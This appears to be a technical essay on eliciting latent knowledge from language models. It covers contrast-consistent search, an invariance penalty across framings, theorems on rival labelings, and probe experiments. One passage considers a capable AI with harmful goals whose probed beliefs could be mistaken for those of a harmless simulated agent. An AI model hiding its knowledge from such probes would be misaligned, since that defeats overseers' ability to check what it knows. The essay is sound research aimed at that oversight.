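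The hard-question test assumes that uncertainty will show up as intermediate scores, and experiments give some reason to doubt this. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value judgements something in between. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means that the two kinds of statement contribute equally. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones (AUROC above 0.8). Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Another, which repeatedly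 prompts the model with its own earlier answers, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

This shows that a confident reading is poor evidence that there is anything to know, but it does not refute Burns's test. Many people hold firm political views, so even a perfect "what a human would say" feature might be confident about these statements, and Burns would have excluded them. CCS makes this problem worse because its confidence term pushes readings away from 0.5 on every training question, including those where 0.5 is the right reading. At a minimum, the hard questions would have to stay out of the training set. Burns and colleagues listed calibrating the probe's probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

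### Where an invariance penalty would fit

Comparing framings is a natural extension of Burns's argument, but it is not part of his plan. His plan counts only features that the model represents consistently, which excludes "what Bill Gates would think" because that feature appears only under particular prompts. "Truth in the framing" is harder to exclude this way because a model may well compute it for every text it reads, so the penalty is needed for features like this one.

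The combined procedure would be:

1. Put each question into several framings and list the directions that have a low CCS loss.
2. Calculate the invariance penalty for each direction and discard those for which it is large.
3. Apply the hard-question test to the remaining directions.
4. Use joined statements to find which end of the chosen direction means "true".

In the toy example, the added constraints exclude all but one of the rivals to world truth. The penalty removes truth in the framing and the feature that reverses truth only in the role-play. Common belief has no penalty, but it should assign middling probabilities to answers on questions that no human can answer, so the hard-question test removes it. The joined statements then distinguish truth from truth reversed everywhere. The remaining rival is the feature that applies the rules of the wizard's world to every text. On a hard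 question about prime numbers, it gives the same answer as world truth with the same probability, because the wizard's world differs from ours only in its magic. To exclude it, we have to rely on the hypothesis that the model represents few truth-like features and that this is not one of them.

Listing the candidates before choosing among them also avoids a problem with the single combined loss, which favours a sharp common-belief feature over a world-truth feature that weakens in fiction, whatever the weight $\lambda$. The procedure above keeps world truth, even if its combined loss is higher, as long as it appears on the list and has a small enough penalty. This is plausible given the earlier numbers, where the penalty was 0.56 for world truth and 4 for truth in the framing.

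No one appears to have run the whole procedure. Canavan and colleagues name more sophisticated consistency properties among the hopes they did not study.

### Christiano's argument from simplicity

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report that posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems, was sympathetic to Burns's plan but thought its promise came from the simplicity of the probe. If a linear probe can read truth from a model's activations, then the model represents truth very simply. Calculating which answers would look true to someone checking them is far more complicated than a linear probe, so a search restricted to simple probes is unlikely to find a feature that does this. Any feature simple enough to compete would imitate truth only partially, and Christiano thought stricter consistency checks should easily rule it out.

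On this view, other truth-like features are not a big problem, but only if the model represents truth simply. In that case, a probe trained on human labels with a preference for simple solutions would also learn to report the truth, since nearly every other way to fit the labels would be more complicated. Christiano therefore thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth, and that whether to use labels was secondary. For models that understand things humans don't, he thought reporting the truth would more likely than not be simpler than giving whatever answer minimises the training loss, at least for some time past human level.

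Burns conceded that many label-free methods, such as clustering, need truth to be simple. But he thought of his own goal more broadly, as finding enough properties that only truth has all of them. He pointed out that CCS also works with nonlinear probes.

Christiano's argument is convincing for features that imitate truth to satisfy a checker, but less so for features tied to a framing. A model may represent "true in this story" as simply as "true in the world", since the first is not an elaborate imitation of the second. Ying and colleagues found that linear probes trained on well-known fiction also worked on empirical facts, so simplicity did not favor either reading in the search. In that case, only a check on which the two readings differ can separate them, and the obvious one is to change the framing.

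### Facts first, persona later

Added constraints can find a truth reading that stays fixed across framings only if the model has one. In a discussion of the results of Farquhar and colleagues, a commenter suspected that a model first computes something like the facts, around its middle layers, and then adjusts them in later layers to suit the context or the persona it is writing as. If so, a probe in the middle layers could read the facts before the adjustment. Researchers could also study the later layers separately to see what the adjustment does.

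Another participant gave a reason why training might produce this arrangement. Even fantasy stories break only a few of the real world's rules. Water is still wet and fire still burns. It is therefore simpler for a model to keep one account of reality and store each story as a small set of changes than to learn every story's world from scratch. The same participant described a family in which the children want cookies they believe are in the kitchen, but their father has eaten them all. The model has to predict that the children will find none. Averaging the characters' beliefs gives the wrong continuation, so the model needs a separate record of what is actually the case.

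The absence of the cookies is a fact within the story, so the cookie example shows that a model needs to separate truth in the story from the characters' beliefs. It doesn't show that the model also separates truth in the story from truth in the real world. The person who proposed the facts-first hypothesis worried that a model that has only learned to predict human text has no independent access to the facts, so what it settles on first may be closer to a weighted average of human opinion. That person also doubted that the model would store facts about the world and widely shared material such as vampire lore in recognisably different ways.

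For the invariance penalty, the hypothesis implies that a good probe's readings should differ little between framings in the middle layers and more in the later ones. Later experiments have looked for this pattern layer by layer.

### CCS under misleading prompts

The earliest evidence that an internal reading can hold steady while a model's output gets worse comes from Burns and colleagues. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, for example that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and that the square root of banana is 42. They hoped a model would imitate the pattern and keep answering incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with this prefix, averaged over ten datasets.

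| Model | Direct answers, no prefix | Direct answers, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The prefix had a large effect on only one model, UnifiedQA. Its direct answers lost 9.5 points, while CCS gained 1.7. The absurd answers mostly didn't affect the other models, so their results are little evidence of how well CCS works when a model's outputs are wrong. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more than the direct answers did.

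The robust result comes from probes on the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. With probes on the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, not far above that of the direct answers. The facts-first hypothesis would predict this difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probes' position, because the inputs differed too. For the encoder probes, the researchers gave the encoder both the question and the proposed answer, while for the decoder probes they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder.

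The prefix also may not have made the model imitate falsehood. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format. On film reviews, the model's outputs looked more like confusion than a consistent false view, because "positive" and "negative" both became less likely and irrelevant words became more likely. Many of those words were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix.

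For the question of framings, the more important limit is that the prefix in this experiment doesn't set up a fictional world with different answers for CCS to learn. A negative film review is still negative after a prefix about the square root of banana. In a wizard story, by contrast, "spells can lift objects" is true, so a probe could learn the story's answer instead of the real one.

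## The view that the constraint only moves the ambiguity

Even if the invariance penalty keeps a probe from learning a story's answers, the probe may still learn something other than real-world truth. Farquhar and colleagues made the general case for this worry in December 2023, when they proved that the CCS loss treats every yes-or-no property of the questions alike. They also predicted that methods with stricter conditions could still pick up the beliefs of agents a model simulates. They did not consider an invariance penalty, but their theorems extend to one with little work.

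### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could give the correct answer, the popular answer or the result of a coin toss. By Theorem 1, some probe has zero CCS loss and gives each question $q_i$ the averaged reading $h(q_i)$.

To prove it, let the probe output $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h(q_i)$ for the "No" text. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - (1-(1-h(q_i)))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

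$$\tfrac12\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1-h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i)$$

The confidence term is zero because either $h(q_i)$ or $1-h(q_i)$ is always 0.

Burns and colleagues justified CCS on the grounds that few other features in a language model are likely to share truth's consistency properties. Theorem 1 doesn't refute this, because it concerns labelings and not what a model represents. But it shows that the loss doesn't limit the number of rivals to truth. Whether a given model represents only a few of them has to be established by experiment.

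A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach the one in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, some probe has exactly the same loss and gives the answers on the list. It matches the original probe, except that on each question where the original disagrees with the list, both outputs are replaced by one minus their value.

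For example, outputs of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss, however, falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because that term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a flaw in CCS. It means that a probe forced to give every text the same output does best at 0.4, when there is no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. They proved Theorem 2 for a corrected confidence term, which they also used in their experiments:

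$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\;p(x_i^-),\;1-p(x_i^+),\;1-p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

In the example, this is 0.01 both before and after the change.

### Extending the theorems to several framings

The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose that each question appears in $F$ framings, and let the probe output $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h(q_i)$ for the "No" text in every one of them. By Theorem 1, the CCS loss is zero within each framing. Every averaged reading $r_{i,f}$ equals $h(q_i)$, so the invariance penalty is

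$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{f<g}\left(h(q_i)-h(q_i)\right)^2 = 0$$

Any labeling that depends only on the question therefore has a total loss of zero, for every weight $\lambda$ and any number of framings. The converse holds when $\lambda$ is positive, because a CCS loss of zero forces every reading to be exactly 0 or 1, and a penalty of zero forces the readings of each question to agree across framings. So the penalty rules out exactly the labelings that change with the framing.

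Theorem 2 extends in the same way. Reversing a probe's outputs for one question in every framing changes each reading $r$ to $1-r$ and leaves the squared differences between framings the same. In the earlier example, a world-truth feature that fades in fiction gave readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for a true statement. A common-belief feature that faded by the same amounts would have the same total loss at every $\lambda$.

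On this view, the constraint replaces one ambiguity with another. With CCS alone, we don't know whether a probe reads truth in the world, truth in the story or a character's belief. The penalty makes the probe's readings independent of the framing, but they could still track what is true, what most people think, what textbooks contain, or what one well-informed agent believes, and we don't know which.

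Adding more rules of logic doesn't settle this either. Joining the four statements of the toy example in pairs with "and" produces six more statements, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label all ten. Only 16 of these obey the rule that a joined statement is true exactly when both its parts are, because the labels of the original four determine the other six. But those 16 include every possible labeling of the original four, so logic still leaves the answers to independent questions open. Each of the 16 also matches the beliefs of some possible person whose views are perfectly logical and perhaps very strange.

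### The beliefs of simulated agents

The problem arises even if a model represents only some of these possible people, as long as their beliefs differ from its own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent such agents, because simulating others is useful. A reasonably coherent agent's beliefs obey the same consistency rules as knowledge, so a method that adds further rules may still find the agent's beliefs. The researchers do expect better methods to avoid crude distractions, such as a random word at the end of a prompt.

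They also reject Burns's claim that a model has only a few truth-like features. Through superposition, a model can represent more features than its activations have entries, by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. It could therefore keep track of the views of many people and groups. Even if there were only a few plausible candidates, the researchers see no easy way to tell which one is the model's knowledge.

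The simulated agents need not be human or limited to what humans know. A highly capable AI system with harmful goals would probably have a good model of an equally capable system with harmless goals. It might also represent an agent exactly like itself except for being wrong about one thing, because reasoning about what would follow if one were wrong is useful. Suppose this agent and the model disagree on only one of 1,000 questions, which may be the one we care about. The agent's beliefs are as confident as the model's on questions that no human can answer, so Burns's hard-question test does not exclude a feature that tracks them. If the model represents those beliefs in every framing, the invariance penalty doesn't exclude that feature either.

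How much the penalty helps depends on when a model represents these agents. If it represents the fortune-teller's beliefs only while it reads about her, a feature for those beliefs gives different readings in different framings, and the penalty excludes it. The researchers think it likely that some features appear only under particular prompts. But they add that the model's own knowledge may be one of these, in which case the penalty would also penalize the feature we want.

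A simulated agent with a few simple opinions may be more consistent than the system that simulates it, which is another reason to doubt that consistency favours knowledge. The researchers do not expect even a very capable system to have perfectly consistent beliefs, because calculating the probabilities of many connected statements is intractable in general, even approximately.

### Random words

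Farquhar and colleagues tested whether, in practice, unsupervised methods pick up something other than knowledge. Their main model was Chinchilla, and they took activations from layer 30 of 80. They compared CCS, the principal-component method and k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

The simplest experiment, the original random-word test, added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All three methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%, when they were added. The principal-component method and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its probes identified the last word with 100% accuracy.

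Such a probe works like the one in Theorem 1. With "Banana", it outputs 1 for the answer "positive" and 0 for "negative", and with "Shed" it does the reverse. It can do this only if the model has a separate direction for the combination of answer and word.

One researcher found this so implausible that he ran an experiment to disprove it. He put "Alice:" before half of a set of statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest, and half of the statements contained "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B's activations detected almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination the model has no obvious use for. The probe no longer worked when he shuffled the model's weights, so the network's size alone doesn't explain the result. The directions for such combinations were less prominent than those for the name or the "not" alone. Still, the result makes it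 more plausible that a model has a direction for "true in a plain question, false in a role-play", which is the kind of feature the invariance penalty excludes.

The penalty would have solved the problem of the random words if every review had appeared once with "Banana" and once with "Shed". A probe that detects the word would output 1 for one version and 0 for the other, and would incur a penalty of $\lambda$ per review. In the actual experiment, each review had only one of the words. If that word had stayed the same when the review was presented as a plain question, a story and a role-play, that probe's penalty would have been zero. Someone has to suspect that the word matters before they can vary it, and real datasets may contain patterns that nobody has noticed, for example that every question begins with either "What" or "Why". The cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues is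 a better remedy here, because it looks for such groups automatically.

### Alice's stated opinion

In the experiment where Alice calls each review positive or negative at random, mentioning her opinion once was enough to mislead the methods on Chinchilla in every layer the researchers examined. T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions, was more resistant. Even when the researchers repeated her opinion five times in different words, only some of the CCS probes tracked it.

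An invariance penalty should work well in this case. If each review is shown twice, once with Alice calling it positive and once with her calling it negative, a probe for her opinion changes its reading, while a probe for the review's tone does not. The researchers allow that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. That reading would also change with her word, so we don't need to know which explanation is right.

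The effect also appears in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Canavan and colleagues gave it pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and most stayed within 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement lowered accuracy the most because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

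### Alice's implied opinion

The topic-sorting experiment, in which Alice always answers wrongly about companies, comes closest to fiction, because the probe would have to track what a character would say. The prompt contains three worked examples, and a comparison version has Alice answer all three correctly. Half the test texts were about companies, and the rest came from 13 other categories. The researchers used only those other categories to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "true". If they had included companies, they might have reversed a probe that followed Alice's wrong answers about companies and missed the effect.

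Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on companies, though CCS remained fairly accurate on the other topics. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. But the activations formed four clusters, which a method could have divided either by the correct answer or by whether the text was about a company.

The two versions of the prompt can serve as framings of the same text. "What Alice would say" then differs between the versions for every text about a company, so the penalty excludes it. The penalty would not have excluded a different failure on the smaller model T5-11B, where CCS had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. That depends only on the text, so it is the same in both versions.

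Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the main result on smaller models, even though the prompt changed those models' answers. On texts about companies, the anti-capitalist Alice reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. The principal-component method, applied to Mistral-7B's activations, was still right about every one of these texts. The correct topic therefore remained easy to read from the model even when its output followed the character, which supports the hope that a stable reading exists underneath the role. But Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to size, since Chinchilla is ten times larger than Mistral-7B. If so, a character's view becomes more prominent as models grow, and results from small models are too optimistic.

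### The professor prompt

The fourth experiment added no distraction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with the plain, literal and Professor Smith prompts that Laurito and colleagues later adopted. Someone might reasonably choose any of the three prompts.

On Chinchilla, the methods did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two prompts. The improvement was largest for the principal-component method and k-means. The pattern was less clear on the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods were detecting knowledge, an instruction to take questions literally should make no difference. Laurito and colleagues found many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA, and their results on it varied too much to support a conclusion, so they relied on a different set of misconceptions.

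An invariance penalty might not help here, because it would require the three readings to agree, and they could all agree on the misconception. Suppose a world-truth feature is weak under the plain prompt and strong under the professor prompt, while common belief is fairly strong under both. The table gives hypothetical readings for an answer that the feature classifies as true. For an answer it classifies as false, the reading is one minus the number shown. The losses are per question and assume that the outputs in each pair sum to one.

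| Feature | Reading, plain | Reading, professor | Loss, plain only | Loss, professor only | Loss, both with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 + 0.09λ |
| Common belief | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A probe trained on the professor prompt alone finds world truth, but one trained on both prompts finds common belief, and raising $\lambda$ makes this worse. Someone without labels cannot know in advance that the professor prompt is better. Farquhar and colleagues object that the choice of prompt has a large effect and no principled basis. With an invariance penalty, the researcher chooses a set of prompts instead of one, and the same objection applies to that choice.

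### A rival that stays the same in every framing

The Alice experiments may make the penalty look better than it is, because their distractions are easy to vary while the question stays fixed. Political leaning is harder to remove. When Canavan and colleagues asked for factual accuracy, nearly every method sorted the statements by leaning instead. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. A statement that leans left in a plain question still leans left inside a wizard story, so the penalty for this feature should be close to zero, even though the feature has little to do with truth and is more prominent than truth in the model.

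They found the same thing with comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods' answers matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. Toxicity is also a property of the comment rather than the framing.

A stricter logical condition might exclude political leaning. Whether two statements joined by "and" are true together depends on whether each is true, but no such rule determines which way a liberal statement joined to a conservative one leans. However, "what a typical liberal would call true" follows the rule for "and" as well as truth does, and it can stay the same in every framing. Canavan and colleagues did not test whether their methods had found such a feature.

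### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems show only that suitable probes exist. Those probes may not be linear, and training may not find them.

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, while 1,000 questions in three framings give only 6,000 activations, two for each question in each framing. Unless these activations are highly redundant, the probe can fit almost any pattern of readings on the training questions, including one that follows a list of coin tosses in all three framings. But nothing in the model corresponds to those coin tosses, so on new questions the same probe should give inconsistent readings that change with the framing. We can check this without labels by calculating the total loss on held-out questions. The rival readings that pass this check track something the model represents, such as common belief or political leaning.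 There are far fewer of these than the theorems allow, but they are the most likely to mislead us.

Prominence seems to be the main factor in which of these features a probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS with those of the principal-component method, which doesn't use the consistency rule. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent, which suggests that the consistency rule has little effect on which feature is found. An invariance penalty could have more effect, because it can give two equally prominent features different losses, but only when one of them changes with the framing.

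### How good the evidence for simulated beliefs is

The experiments clearly show that unsupervised methods can find something other than knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that the methods find the beliefs of simulated agents, which the argument about future methods depends on. The random-word experiment doesn't involve a belief, and in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, matching words explains the results equally well. The topic-sorting experiment is better evidence, but Alice follows a very simple rule, and a probe could reproduce her answers without the model having any general representation of what she believes.

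The researchers looked for a more realistic case and did not find one. They built a dataset of statements that imply a political position associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would pick up the beliefs of people who hold that position. CCS produced many probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. The researchers suggest that the hypothesis may be wrong, Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, their code may have contained an error, or there may have been no robust direction to find. They are certain that the probes did not generalize well from the training statements to the statements used to interpret them.

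This made them only slightly less confident. Most still put the probability that CCS can discover the beliefs of other agents at 90 to 95%, and one put it at 75%. Those estimates are high for a hypothesis whose most direct test failed, and they rest largely on the argument that simulating agents is useful. The later finding about political leaning gives the hypothesis some support because it shows that a politically loaded feature can be more prominent than truth, but it doesn't show that the feature represents anyone's beliefs.

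### What would change the researchers' minds

Five of the six researchers were also over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly in making AI systems safe. They leaned towards the same view of the wider class of unsupervised consistency-based methods, which would include an invariance penalty, but with only 70% confidence. They named three findings that would make them substantially more optimistic.

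One is a demonstration, based on a model's inner workings, that the model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates. They find such a difference moderately plausible. They say a method would then have to search for whatever is specific to the model's own knowledge, and they tried and failed to think of a way to do this. Stability across framings is a candidate if the model keeps representing its own knowledge as the simulated agents change. It would not distinguish the model's knowledge from that of an agent the model always represents.

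The invariance penalty is an unsupervised loss, but its logical structure gives no strong reason to expect it to identify the model's own knowledge, because common belief and every other labeling that depends only on the question also have a loss of zero. Any case for the penalty has to rest on evidence about which features models have.

The last is an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. The researchers consider this one of their central disagreements with the inventors of CCS. A probe that matches human labels on most of a dataset may equally have found what the model knows or what some simulated agent knows, since both would agree with the labels most of the time. Burns's hard-question test doesn't answer this objection, because it chooses among candidates and assumes the right one is already on the list. The invariance penalty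 can remove candidates from that list, but if world truth was never on it, any candidate that survives in every framing is still wrong.

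## The view that a truth reading should change with the context

Both views so far assume that a probe for world truth should give a statement the same reading whatever text surrounds it. But that text may contain information about the statement, in which case a good reading should change. A model that only ever plays roles may also have no underlying belief that could stay the same across them.

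### When the context is evidence

Nobody can judge whether "The children are wet" is true without context. A probe should give the statement a reading close to 1 after a description of a picture in which children play in water, and close to 0 after a description of children asleep in bed. If the two descriptions count as framings, the invariance penalty raises the loss for a probe that gets both right.

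Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how probes behave in such cases. They call the earlier sentence the premise and the later one the hypothesis. In their pairs, the premise either supports or contradicts the hypothesis. Some pairs describe a picture that is not shown to the model, so it has no way to check what the picture contains. Others come from school science, which the model may have learned in training. In one example, the premise is that New York lies in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is about whether its shortest days are in December or June.

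Each hypothesis appeared in five contexts: alone, after a premise marked as correct, after the same premise marked as incorrect, after a premise with its letters replaced at random, and after an unrelated premise. Every text ended with the word "correct" or "incorrect", applied to the hypothesis, and the two versions form a contrast pair.

The researchers trained CCS and their own variant of it, contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a direction along which the two halves of a pair are mirror images. Its results vary less between training runs than those of CCS. They also trained two probes with labels, logistic regression and mass-mean probing, the second of which takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. For each method, they trained one version on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses with affirmed premises. The models were Llama 2 with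 7 and 13 billion parameters, and two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after.

### Four error scores

The scores compare unwanted movements of a probe with the movement that the real premise causes. Let $p(h)$ be the reading of the hypothesis alone and $p(h;q^+)$ its reading after the affirmed premise. The premise effect is

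$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$$

With $q^-$ for the premise called incorrect, $\tilde q$ for the random letters and $q'$ for the unrelated premise, the four scores are

$$E_1 = \left|\frac{p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)}{PE}\right|, \qquad E_2 = \left|\frac{p(h;q')-p(h)}{PE}\right|$$

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h)}{PE},\,0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

Suppose a hypothesis has a truth reading of 0.5 alone, 0.9 after its premise, 0.6 when the text calls the premise incorrect, and 0.7 after random letters. The premise effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so $E_1$ is 0.5, $E_3$ is 0.25 and $E_4$ is 0.75.

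$E_3$ and $E_4$ correspond to two policies that a model might follow. If the model accepts what the text says, a supporting premise that the text calls incorrect should not raise the truth reading of the hypothesis, and $E_3$ is zero. $E_4$ is zero if the model relies instead on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, since what the text calls the premise should then make no difference. No probe can score zero on both, because their sum is always at least 1.

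The table gives results for the smaller Llama 2, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Accuracy and both readings are for hypotheses that follow an affirmed premise.

| Data | Probe | Trained on | Accuracy | Supported | Contradicted | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | CCS | hypotheses alone | 71% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Science | CCS | with premises | 91% | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
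| Science | logistic regression | hypotheses alone | 93% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | logistic regression | with premises | 96% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures | CCS | hypotheses alone | 73% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Pictures | CCS | with premises | 95% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pictures | logistic regression | hypotheses alone | 85% | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
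| Pictures | logistic regression | with premises | 95% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The readings clearly follow the premises. If a probe gave the same hypothesis a reading of 0.97 after one description and 0.08 after another, as the best CCS probe's averages suggest could happen, the invariance penalty would be 0.79λ even though both readings were right. Probes trained on hypotheses alone also responded to premises, though less strongly. Most probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, which were right 80% of the time on science and 62% on pictures.

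But the readings also moved when they shouldn't have. For the probes trained on hypotheses alone, $E_1$ and $E_2$ were mostly close to 1, so a string of meaningless letters moved the reading about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error. The larger Llama 2 was not consistently better, and on science its logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses alone had an $E_1$ of 1.80. An invariance penalty would be right for meaningless contexts, since random letters are not evidence about daylight in New York. The study therefore supports requiring the same reading when the context carries no information, but it is evidence against that requirement when the context is informative.

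On science, the readings of probes trained with premises depended mostly on whether the text called the premise correct. CCS gave supported hypotheses 0.86 after a premise called correct and 0.56 after the same premise called incorrect, although these premises are school facts that the model could have learned. On pictures, calling the description incorrect had much less effect. Supported hypotheses still read 0.79, compared with an average of 0.50 for all hypotheses without a description. Mentioning children in water may have been enough to raise the reading for "wet". This is more likely than the model relying on its own judgment, since it had no picture to check.

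Schouten and colleagues found that in every layer where a probe did better than chance, the premises affected its output. This counts against the facts-first hypothesis, which predicts an early stage before any adjustment to context. The result isn't decisive, because all these premises were evidence about the question, and a model could take in evidence early and adjust to a story late.

The truth direction may also change when context is added. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the truth directions with and without context across four models and four datasets. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the early layers and converged in the middle layers. A single probe is therefore most likely to work for both conditions in the middle layers.

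Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions, which CCS does not check. In the larger Llama 2, they took premises that the text called correct and, without changing the text, shifted their activations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. Readings of supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and readings of contradicted ones rose. A premise's position along the direction thus partly determines the hypothesis's position. The direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent reflection, even though logistic regression was the most accurate probe. A feature that takes part in inference in this way should respond to context.

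### Whether there is a belief beneath the roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the other reason to doubt the condition. It discusses base models, which have only learned to predict text. A base model can be turned into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a short script that introduces a helpful assistant. The model then writes the assistant's lines as it would write any other character's. The researchers call the model, together with the procedure that picks its words, a simulator. Its characters can have beliefs in the sense that they talk as a person with those beliefs would. The researchers describe the simulator as "role-play all the way down", with no beliefs of its own.

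They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object, and each answer narrows the range of possible objects. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The researchers think a chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way. If its beliefs are also unsettled, looking for the belief that all its roles share may be like looking for the object before the chatbot has named one.

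If such a model's only truth-like feature were truth in the framing, that feature would have a total loss of 4λ in the earlier toy example, where λ is the weight of the invariance penalty. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would have a loss of 3, so training would select this useless probe at any weight above 0.75. The useless probe is easy to recognise. The result would be worse if most characters agreed, because training could then select a feature for what nearly every character would say. That feature would be stable and confident, but it would amount to common belief.

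The role-play account does not rule out a world-truth feature. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, which says that France are the champions. They think the chatbot is playing a truthful person who speaks from the standpoint of 2018, rather than literally believing what it says. They allow that such a character can be wrong "in good faith" because the weights contain incorrect information. But information in the weights is all that Farquhar and colleagues meant by knowledge. If the model uses the same stored information about France for every truthful character it plays, a probe could read that information without the model having beliefs in any richer sense.

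The researchers who proposed this account take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. They also say it is unclear how well the account applies after further training, when the distinction between simulator and character may begin to break down. Almost every chat model in use has had such training. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) is still wary of crediting models with literal beliefs, but its caution concerns simple conversational agents.

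Shanahan and colleagues also compare contexts, but for a different purpose. They imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and the other knows only its age. The dealer lies to each about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so someone who plays both buyers and asks the same questions can expose the lies. A character that is honestly mistaken gives much the same answer each time. A stable answer can therefore be evidence against deception, but it can't show that the answer is true.

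### "Spells can lift objects" and "in the story, spells can lift objects"

Some of the conflict disappears once we distinguish two claims that the same words can express. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in *Truth in fiction* (1978) that sentences about stories often have an unspoken prefix, "in such-and-such a fiction". A reader who closes the wizard book and says that spells can lift objects usually means that they can in the story. With the prefix, the sentence is true of the real world, because the book does tell such a story, but without the prefix it is false. Changing the framing can change which claim the words express, but not whether either claim is true.

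Requiring the same truth reading across framings makes sense only if the reading is meant to apply to the claim without its prefix. If it is meant to apply to the whole prefixed claim, such as a sentence that begins "Suppose that", the requirement may penalize a world-truth feature that correctly tracks whether the prefixed claim is true.

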